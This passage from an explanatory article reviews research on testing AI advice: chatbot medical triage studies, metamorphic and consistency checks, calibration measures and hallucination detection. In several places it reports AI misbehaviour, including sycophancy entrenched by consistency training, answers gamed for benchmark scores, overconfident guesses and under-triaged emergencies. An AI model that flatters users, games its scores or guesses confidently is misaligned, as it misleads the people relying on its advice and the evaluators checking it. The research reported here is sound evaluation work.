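N is the number of responses, m is the number per vignette and ρ is how strongly responses to the same vignette resemble each other, from 0 to 1. The 64 responses would count as 64 independent cases if ρ were 0 and as four if it were 1. The results for the four vignettes imply a ρ of about 0.6, so the responses count as about six cases. Even six is an overestimate, because the four vignettes cover only two illnesses.

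The same referee had earlier questioned how few emergencies the study covered, so the researchers added four textbook ones, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right, although the researchers collected these later in January, when OpenAI may already have changed the model. Combining all six illnesses lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure is the chatbot's error rate for emergencies in general. The reference class problem applies here too, because nobody chose the illnesses to match the emergencies that people ask the chatbot about.

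### The same patients in other formats

The study's prompt was unlike an ordinary question to a chatbot. The researchers told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information in the message and to choose one letter, even if it would normally ask a question first. An OpenAI spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The referee had raised a similar concern, and the researchers acknowledged that they had not tried any other wording.

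Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, first with the original prompt and then rewritten as messages a patient might send. The models answered the rewritten messages either freely or with a single letter. Two other language models read the free answers and assigned each a letter.

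The table shows how often each system sent the patient to the emergency department in the four emergency vignettes. Where the two judges disagreed, it gives both counts.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt, 16 versions | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free answer | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with findings | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
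| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with findings | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The format made much less difference across all 60 vignettes, with accuracy between 79% and 84%. But for the emergencies, the same models could look fairly safe or as bad as ChatGPT Health, depending on the format.

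The free answers help to explain this. Across all the vignettes, about 60% were conditional plans, such as going to the emergency department if a glucose reading is above a certain level. More than a third included a question for the patient. Every free answer that the judges scored as under-triage in the four emergencies received a C, but for the two symptoms-only vignettes the advice was typically to be seen the same day, with instructions for when to go to the emergency department. The scale has no letter for same-day care, so a judge has to choose between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now", neither of which matches that advice.

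A forced letter can also make a model look worse. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used an asthma case of their own and asked each model for each kind of answer 25 times. With a forced letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. With free answers, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked inside three smaller open-weight models and traced the format effect mainly to the point where the model selects its answer. The direction of the effect again depended on the model.

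### What the replication leaves open

The replication's title states a claim from its first version that has since been withdrawn. The latest version concludes only that measured accuracy depends on the format. Each format produced new answers, so a model may have given different advice when it replied with a D than when it wrote a conditional plan. The experiment therefore cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the advice is scored.

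The replication did not test ChatGPT Health either, because the product was unavailable in the researchers' region. They tested other models directly, without whatever instructions and settings OpenAI had added to the product. None of these was the model that ran ChatGPT Health, which Ramaswamy and colleagues recorded as a version of GPT-5 mini, so better results from them do not show that the product was safe.

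The comparison between 17% and 52% is also unfair, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out. The six models they tested saw only the standard version of each vignette, which describes a white man and includes no remark and no obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four standard versions. It triaged the standard version of the ketoacidosis vignette with findings correctly, and all five of its failures on that vignette were in other versions. The main replication did not test the other models on those versions, so it cannot explain the failures.

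### Who decides what counts as an error?

The three physicians who set the answer key agreed closely, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But all three were also authors of the study and worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled, so their agreement does not show that other doctors would reach the same answers.

A physician on the replication team often disagreed with the answer key. The physician reviewed a small sample of responses, chosen to include many hard cases, and then looked again at 15 contested ones. The physician's own choice of urgency fell within the key's range for fewer than half of those 15. The physician also disagreed about the asthma case, and did not think that D was the only right answer. If C is also accepted for that case, 28 of the 33 errors disappear and the under-triage rate falls from 52% to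 8%.

One physician's opinion is not enough to overturn the answer key, especially when that physician co-wrote the critique. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite published asthma guidelines for their answer and argue that the signs pointed to approaching respiratory failure. A larger panel of emergency doctors who took no part in either study and had not seen the models' answers would be better placed to decide. Until someone convenes one, the 52% depends on a medical judgement that doctors dispute. The five ketoacidosis failures are harder to excuse, because ChatGPT Health identified the condition from the test results and still recommended waiting for up to two days.

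### Why the wording of a test is itself a context

A language model receives a test's instructions in the same message as details such as a friend's remark, and either can change the advice. An instruction to choose one letter and ask no questions suits someone who cannot reply, but most people who consult a chatbot can reply.

The effect of a detail can also vary between models. In a smaller check, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on all 16 original versions of each of two emergency vignettes. One was the ketoacidosis vignette without findings, which ChatGPT Health had got right every time. GPT-5.2 also sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 versions. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in all eight versions without the misleading remark, but in only one of the eight with it. Nobody could have predicted this from the results for ChatGPT Health, where the remark had no significant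 effect on clear cases.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies. OpenAI has renamed the product Health in ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. OpenAI also reports that its GPT-5.6 models outperform GPT-5.5 on its own test of difficult health tasks. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which compared three models, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory scenarios (8%). That is much better than 52%, but the cases and scoring differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to progress.

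Test scores also depend on the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% accuracy. But half of the vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50%, with an under-triage rate of zero.

With enough repetitions, outside tests can show that changing a particular detail changes a particular system's answers in a particular format. Testers don't need access to the model's internals or agreement about the right answer to show this. To judge whether the change is an improvement, they need a defensible answer key. Anyone applying the result to their own question also needs a reason to think the system would respond the same way to their wording.

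Evaluators can test that last assumption by varying the format as well. If Ramaswamy and colleagues had crossed their 16 versions with two message styles and two kinds of answer, they would have needed 64 versions of each vignette, or 3,840 responses in all. They could have seen whether the friend's remark had the same effect when the chatbot answered freely.

Such a test would still stop after one message. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that their results are, if anything, too favourable to the chatbot, because in other research members of the public left out symptoms and misapplied correct advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot in ordinary use can ask for what is missing, so the results could be either too favourable or too unfavourable. They propose scripting the patient's replies so that the model can ask questions before evaluators score its advice. This would better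 test the advice a woman on warfarin would get if she did not think to mention the drug.

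## How can advice be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

If someone takes a job in another city on a chatbot's advice, nobody will learn how staying would have turned out. Other advice depends on taste, or on a judgement that experts dispute, such as how urgent the asthma case in the triage study was. Evaluators can't score such advice as right or wrong because they have no ground truth.

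Even where a right answer exists, the answer key may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from physicists, each with a definite answer that a world expert could typically reach in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model working with web search and other tools, at first seemed to get several wrong. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the model's answers matched the corrected ones, bringing its final score to 49 out of 50.

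*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of very hard questions. The audit found that the benchmark was at fault in 86 of the 98 questions with rejected answers, the grading in four and the model in only eight. Leaving out the faulty questions and correcting the grading raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 47% to 79%. Experts are most likely to recheck an answer key when a good model disagrees with it, so mistakes that the model shares with the key may go unnoticed.

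Without a trustworthy answer key, evaluators can still compare a system's answers with one another. If two answers to the same factual question contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

### Asking again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating a question can produce a different answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model work through each reasoning problem several times and took the most common final answer. This was more accurate than a single attempt for all four models they tried, probably because correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do.

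Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used repetition to detect invented facts. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each. In the most successful variant of their method, a language model judges whether each new version supports a given sentence of the original. The sentence's score is:

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

N is the number of new versions, and each x is 0 if that version supports the sentence and 1 if it does not. If five of 20 versions support a claim about where someone was born, the claim scores 0.75 and is probably invented. The average scores of whole passages correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of their accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match.

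Looking for disagreement between repeated answers works when a model guesses differently each time, but a model that has learned something false will repeat it. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied questions on which a model's standard answer and 15 random samples all contained the same mistake. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many of these consistent errors, or slightly more. A leading detection method based on disagreement between samples did about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse, at telling consistent errors from correct answers. The models date from 2024 and the questions covered trivia and science, so the error rates may not hold for current systems.

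Asking a different model helps more. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently got a question wrong, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

### Changing the question in a known way

Repetition also leaves the context unchanged, so it can't show whether a chatbot would respond to a new fact. Metamorphic testing can show this. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to establish. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates it with a program that squares numbers. The program should give the same result for 8,317 and −8,317, for example, and a tester can check this without knowing the square.

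Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation as a rule of this form:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here x₁ and x₂ are two inputs and f is the system. If the inputs are related by Rᵢ, the outputs should be related by Rₒ. Some rules require the outputs to be the same, and others require them to differ. For the woman with the sore back, the story about her sister's piano should not change the advice about ibuprofen, but the mention of warfarin should change it from yes to no. A metamorphic test is a counterfactual test with a rule, fixed in advance, about whether the answer should change.

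Advice can be checked against rules that follow from logic alone. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. They also had GPT-3.5 decide whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail, then granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. The inconsistency is visible without knowing whether the suspect deserves bail, but the test does not show which decision is wrong.

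A failure of this kind is weaker evidence about the system as a whole. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, occasionally gave very different ratings to the same position after they rotated or mirrored the board. An amateur could spot the contradiction but would still do better following Leela's advice than their own judgement.

Rules about ordinary language are less dependable than rules of logic. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three models, which broke the rules 18% of the time on average. But when they checked 937 of the apparent failures by hand, only about 60% were real. The rest were false alarms, for reasons such as the automatic rewording changing the meaning or both answers being acceptable.

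### Four tests for one recommendation

Vardi and Sedoc combine these methods to grade a single recommendation by its epistemic warrant, the range of situations over which it has support. Nobody can observe this range directly, so they estimate it with a "reliance certificate", a record of whether a model keeps choosing the same option under four kinds of test.

One of their illustrative questions is whether a laptop or a tablet is preferable for college students. If the model recommends a laptop, their procedure would continue as follows:

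1. **Repeat the question.** The evaluator asks it 10 more times in exactly the same words.
2. **Rephrase it.** The evaluator swaps the order of the two options, asks which is worse instead of which is better, does both at once, and replaces a word with a close synonym. When the question is which is worse, a consistent model should answer "tablet".
3. **Narrow the context.** A second language model writes eight versions about more specific groups, such as engineering students.
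4. **Widen the context.** It writes eight more versions about broader or neighbouring groups, such as students in general or high-school students.

Each time the model's preference switches to the tablet counts as a reversal. The grade depends on which test produces the first reversal:

| Grade | Reversals | What the user should settle next |
|---|---|---|
| No Warrant | At least one when repeating or rephrasing | Whether the recommendation has any basis |
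| Conditional Warrant | None when repeating or rephrasing, at least one in a narrower context | Which narrower case applies |
| Basic Warrant | None in the first three tests, at least one in a wider context | Whether the decision goes beyond the original context |
| Strong Warrant | None in any test | Nothing further about context |

Suppose the model recommends the laptop in every repetition and rewording, and for seven of the eight narrower groups, but recommends a tablet for illustration students, who draw a lot. The recommendation gets Conditional Warrant, whatever the model recommends in the wider contexts. If the model had recommended a laptop for illustration students too, and a tablet only for high-school students, the grade would have been Basic Warrant.

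A single reversal decides the grade, whatever the results of later tests. If the model had chosen the tablet in just one of the 10 repetitions, the grade would have been No Warrant. The first test can still miss an unsteady preference, since a model that picks the laptop 90% of the time has a 35% chance of doing so 10 times in a row (0.9¹⁰). The full certificate takes about 30 extra questions, which are easy to automate but tedious to type by hand.

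### How well the grades hold up

Vardi and Sedoc tried the certificate on 100 everyday and professional questions with seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Recommendations that failed one of the first two tests got No Warrant. GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest of these, with 25, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, had the most, with 81. So even the steadiest model changed a quarter of its recommendations when the decision itself was the same.

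Vardi and Sedoc then compared the grades with agreement among people. About 21 people answered each question, and agreement was measured as the difference between the two options' vote counts divided by the total number of votes. A 14–7 split scores 0.33, a unanimous vote scores 1 and an even split scores 0. They expected people to agree more about recommendations with broad support, because it would matter less which kind of student each person had in mind.

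Grade and agreement were moderately correlated for six models, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.59. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.15, which could easily be chance. Adjusting for how long people took to answer, a rough sign of difficulty, made little difference.

Adding the rephrasing test to the repetition test improved the prediction of human agreement for six models, and adding the narrowing test improved it further for four. The widening test made no statistically significant difference for any model. Few recommendations got Basic Warrant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Still, there is little evidence for distinguishing Basic from Strong Warrant.

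Experts had assigned or checked the grades for a separate set of 40 questions beforehand. Certificates from six models matched these grades exactly on 30% to 60% of the questions. Grading every question No Warrant would have matched 25%, and GPT-4.1 nano, which matched 30%, came close to doing that. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 60% and was off by about half a grade on average. The certificates usually put the questions in roughly the right order, but the exact grade of a single recommendation is not very reliable.

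More encouragingly, on the 30 questions where experts had a preferred option, every model recommended that option whenever its certificate was above No Warrant. This is the closest the study comes to testing correctness, although the sample is small and the experts chose questions that they thought had a better answer.

The certificate also may not match the model's stated confidence. One question was whether a musician does better to sell out a 100-seat venue or to sell 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini each reported 100% confidence in their answers but failed both the repetition and rephrasing tests. The question doesn't state whether the musician wants income or a full house, which may be why the answers were unstable. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose whether Spanish or Russian was the more useful language. It reported 45% confidence, but its choice passed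 all four tests. A figure below 50% is odd in a choice between two options, since it implies that the other option is more likely to be better.

### Consistently wrong

Suppose two chatbots recommend ibuprofen over paracetamol for a sore back, but only one switches to paracetamol for people who take warfarin. If one of the narrower versions mentions warfarin, the recommendation from the chatbot that switches gets Conditional Warrant, while the more dangerous chatbot's recommendation could get a better grade, Strong Warrant.

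Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might earn Strong Warrant for everything. They suggest that organisations test each model on varied questions and look for any model that gets the same grade on nearly all of them. They also found that the more capable models in each family came closer to the experts' ordering. Testing on varied questions works well for detecting a model that is stubborn about everything, but it would not expose one that gives sensible advice about laptops and wrong advice about warfarin.

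A metamorphic test would expose it, because the tester would have specified that warfarin must change the answer. Writing that rule takes a pharmacist's knowledge, but one rule covers everyone who takes the drug, so the pharmacist doesn't have to work out the right advice for every patient.

Consistency would also be weaker evidence if developers trained models to achieve it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) favour such training in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, because some faults, such as sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), show up only when one compares answers. They concede that a model might satisfy the training by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, so they propose also rewarding helpfulness. In experiments on models with deliberately induced faults, Africa and Mani (2026, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*)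 found that consistency training reduced some erratic faults but made others worse, especially sycophancy.

Agreement among people does not establish the truth either. For example, Vardi and Sedoc asked people whether coal or solar power has a greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy. The answers split 14–8 (an agreement score of 0.27), so at least eight people chose solar, although coal is far more damaging. (Some may have taken "impact" to mean a benefit.) Models learn from what people write, so they can also share people's misconceptions, which would make the certificate look better than it is. Vardi and Sedoc claim only that support and agreement should be related, and they expected the relationship to be imperfect.

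### Too few tests

No certificate can cover every reasonable version of a question. Vardi and Sedoc observe that incomplete coverage can only make a grade too high, because an extra test may reveal a reversal but cannot remove one. If a recommendation ought to change in 5% of narrower cases, eight cases chosen at random would miss all of them 66% of the time (0.95⁸). They reply that people who know the field can supply the cases that matter. A pharmacist would list warfarin immediately, whereas an automatic generator might suggest office workers and gardeners.

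Random slips can also make a grade too low. If a model has a 1% chance of a random slip on each of 30 questions, about 26% of sound recommendations will be reversed at least once. Vardi and Sedoc suggest repeating a test to see whether a reversal persists, which adds to the cost.

### Reversals that are correct

A model should change its advice when given a relevant fact, as a good adviser would. Vardi and Sedoc agree that not every reversal is a defect. In their account, when a narrower context reverses a recommendation, the original recommendation still stands, and the reversal identifies a condition that the user should check.

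They extend this to the repetition test, where a model may change its answer because the options are about equally good. Their human volunteers split evenly on whether it is harder to win a Nobel Prize or become an astronaut, and six of the seven models got the grade No Warrant. That seems fair for a question with no clear answer. But a model that kept changing its answer about whether a drug was safe would get the same grade, even though a wrong choice there could be disastrous. Vardi and Sedoc therefore say the certificate should be only one input to a decision, and users should demand more scrutiny when the stakes are high or the decision is hard to reverse.

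The list of reversals may be more useful than the grade because users can learn from it what to tell the chatbot. A woman who sees that the answer changes for people who take blood thinners knows to mention her warfarin. She would not know to do so from a grade of Conditional Warrant alone.

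## What does the system's stated confidence tell the user?

Few people will type 30 extra questions about one painkiller, but they can easily ask the chatbot how sure it is. An answer such as "80%" is useful if the chatbot is calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers often summarise calibration as the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a system's answers into bins by stated confidence and calculate:

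ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

N is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in bin m. The share of answers in that bin that are right is accₘ, and their average stated confidence is confₘ. The formula takes the size of each gap, whatever its direction, and weights it by the share of answers in the bin. Here is the calculation for 100 answers from an imaginary chatbot:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Weighted gap (points) |
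|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 2 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 30 | 27 | 90% | 10 | 3 |

The ECE is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 percentage points, or 0.05.

Calibration errors can be large even when the ECE is zero, because errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. Suppose a chatbot states 80% confidence in each of 200 answers. It is right in 95 of the 100 answers for people who take no other medicines, but in only 65 of the 100 for people who take several. Overall, 160 of the 200 answers are right, which matches the stated 80%, so the ECE is zero. A woman who takes warfarin and other medicines would read "80%" even though the chatbot is wrong more than a third of the time for people like her. Someone who takes no other medicines would read the same figure and might ignore advice that is right 95% of the time.

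Calculating the ECE for each half separately would show an error of 15 points in both. But evaluators would have to think of dividing the answers that way, which is the reference class problem again.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, prefer a measure called the Brier score, partly because the ECE depends on how researchers choose the bins. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The chatbot that always states 80% scores 0.16, while one that stated 95% and 65% to the appropriate people would score about 0.14. The Brier score therefore rewards a system for telling the two contexts apart, although an evaluator who saw only the 0.16 would not know that there were two.

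### Token probabilities and stated numbers

A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter C can serve as the model's confidence in answer C. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident and that adjusting a single number could correct much of this. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. They also introduced a score called P(True). To compute it, they gave the model its own answer and asked whether it was true. The score is the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

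Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write certain words, not how likely its answer is to be right. If a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability. A model that has learned something false may also give the false answer a high probability.

Many current models write a chain of thought before answering. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has written that the answer should be C, those words strongly affect the probability of C in the final answer. That probability could be close to 100% even if the reasoning was wrong.

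A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Michael and colleagues did this with 11 models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

In one test, the models were overconfident when the task was hard and underconfident when it was easy, as people tend to be. They were told a person's sex and the minimum age the person had reached, and had to guess the age at death and state how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from US government life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the real figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, and the real figure was 92.0%. Five models marketed as reasoning models did much better than the other six, with an average expected calibration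 error (ECE) of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

ConfidenceBench tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Someone who picked one of the four options at random and stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Even a model that is right 80% of the time would do worse than the random guesser if it always stated 100% confidence, scoring 0.20.

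Some of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models usually stated about 25% confidence for these, so stated confidence can reflect some kinds of missing information. But the missing fact is obvious in the kiosk question, and it is harder to notice when a message leaves out warfarin, because the message looks complete.

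It is less clear what a stated number measures. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect the prompt's wording. In Michael and colleagues' study, the non-reasoning models chose a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, much as people do. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small open models usually state near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong. It also cites evidence that models represent their stated confidence separately from the internal signal that tracks whether they are right. A model that has learned a falsehood can state it with high confidence, since the number comes from the same system as the answer.

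### Semantic entropy

Agreement between repeated answers can also serve as a confidence score. But comparing the exact words makes agreement look too low, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compare meanings instead:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. For short answers, they used ten attempts.
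2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model or a similar program can judge.
3. Find the share p of answers in each group and calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0 bits. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes named the right target for the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a very similar wrong one. If it gave the right target seven times and the wrong one three times, the entropy would be 0.88 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two groups of answers. A user would then have good reason to look up the target.

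Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.790 at separating wrong answers from right ones, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Entropy based on exact wording scored 0.691, and P(True) scored 0.698. The models are now old, and results vary with the test. *BEACON* (2026), which proposes combining semantic entropy with 30 other signals, reports that semantic entropy alone scored only 0.595 on its benchmark.

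The grouping can go wrong too. Asked when a television service launched, one model answered "1998" in some attempts and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. Whether the difference matters depends on why the user is asking.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and they acknowledge that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. The consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, for example, have an entropy of zero. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of one small model's false answers were identical in all ten attempts. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a finding that, on a set of very hard science questions, GPT-4.1 was wrong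 48% of the time even when more than 80% of its answers to a question agreed. The paper also finds that step-by-step reasoning makes errors more consistent, so this weakness may matter more as reasoning models become standard.

### Probes of internal states

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can train a probe, a small program that uses those numbers to predict whether an answer will be right. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests before the model wrote any of it. The probe scored 0.881 on the measure used for semantic entropy, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based only on prompt length. A probe for general questions in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) scored 0.693.

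A probe learns from answers already marked right or wrong, so it can catch some consistent errors that semantic entropy misses. But it may learn to recognise hard questions rather than mistakes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this by controlling for question difficulty. With that control, the model's internal states from early in its reasoning added little to comparisons between answers to different questions, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question.

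Probes also transfer poorly. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues tried did worse on questions from a different collection than the one it was trained on, so a probe trained on trivia may be of little use for questions about drugs.

None of these methods can detect a fact that the user has left out, because they all start from the message as written. Suppose 100 people send a chatbot the same message asking whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. Four of them take warfarin without mentioning it, and ibuprofen is fine for the other 96. A perfectly calibrated chatbot would report 96% confidence in "yes" to everyone, including the four people in danger. It might also answer "yes" in all ten attempts, giving a semantic entropy of zero.

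### Confidence needs its own track record

A confidence score comes from the same opaque system as the recommendation, so a user can't assume it is reliable just because it is a number. Vardi and Sedoc note that checking stated confidence requires an independent standard of correctness, which much advice lacks. They also warn that a model may make a recommendation with high confidence and still reverse it when asked the same question again.

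Even where right answers exist, checking the system's stated confidence against its accuracy takes many scored answers. An evaluator needs about 250 to measure an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. That sample covers only one level of stated confidence, in one context, for one version of the model.

Neither semantic entropy nor P(True) is a probability of being right. An entropy of 0.88 bits might go with 40% accuracy on one kind of question and 70% on another. Developers can convert such a score into a probability using questions with known answers, but the conversion may not hold for other questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, converted P(True) using one collection of factual questions and applied the conversion to another. The models were supposed to answer only when they were at least 75% likely to be right.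 The converted score did worse than an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain".

### Why guessing pays

Some overconfidence may come from how developers train and score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

Suppose a model's best guess at someone's birthday has a 30% chance of being right. A right answer scores 1 point, and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. Over 100 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 30 points and make about 70 false statements. A model that always answers "I don't know" would make no false statements, but it would score 0 and rank last.

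A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If p is the chance of being right and L is the penalty, the expected score for answering is:

p − L(1 − p)

If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and guessing a birthday with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8.

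Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten prominent benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". Their later paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how this kind of scoring can discourage a useful safeguard. They had Gemini 3 Pro answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. The published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% of questions, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who wanted a high accuracy score would therefore leave the safeguard out.

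One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. The four leading models tested this way declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Moon's results suggest that a model may decline more often without taking the penalty into account. In 12 versions of four small open models, the instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% barely changed the rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. The small models apparently responded to the mention of abstaining and were largely unaffected by the number. The four leading models did respond to the number, so this finding may not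 apply to them.

Other researchers question how much of the problem comes from scoring. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both ignorance and incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the argument stronger for multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess may be right, than for open questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another incentive. Developers train models on human ratings, and raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. If so, changing the benchmarks would solve only part of the problem.

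Some tests already penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, and gets 79% of the questions right, so it must get about 12% wrong. When it doesn't give the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one more than half the time, compared with only 4% of the time for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon.

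A model can get a low figure by declining nearly everything it does not know, so a low figure does not mean that it knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest at 8%. The figure still matters to a user, because a factual answer from a model that usually declines when it does not know is better evidence than the same answer from one that usually guesses.

### When the chatbot should ask

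Asking for missing context is better than declining to answer. In the example of the 100 people with sore backs, if the chatbot has to be at least 90% confident to answer, it answers at 96% and gives dangerous advice to the four people on warfarin. If it has to be 99% confident, it declines, and the other 96 people get no help. If it asks what other medicines they take, it can advise all 100 correctly.

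Current models sometimes respond with clarifying questions, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues found in their triage experiments, but many guess when they should do so. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for, without saying where the letters came from. All three gave a specific, wrong answer, and none responded with a question about the context. ChatGPT gave its guess after stating that the meaning depends on context. This is only one question, but it fits the LHAW study's finding that agents cannot reliably recognise when information is missing.

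More reasoning may not solve this. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, measured whether models decline questions they cannot properly answer. It found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining.

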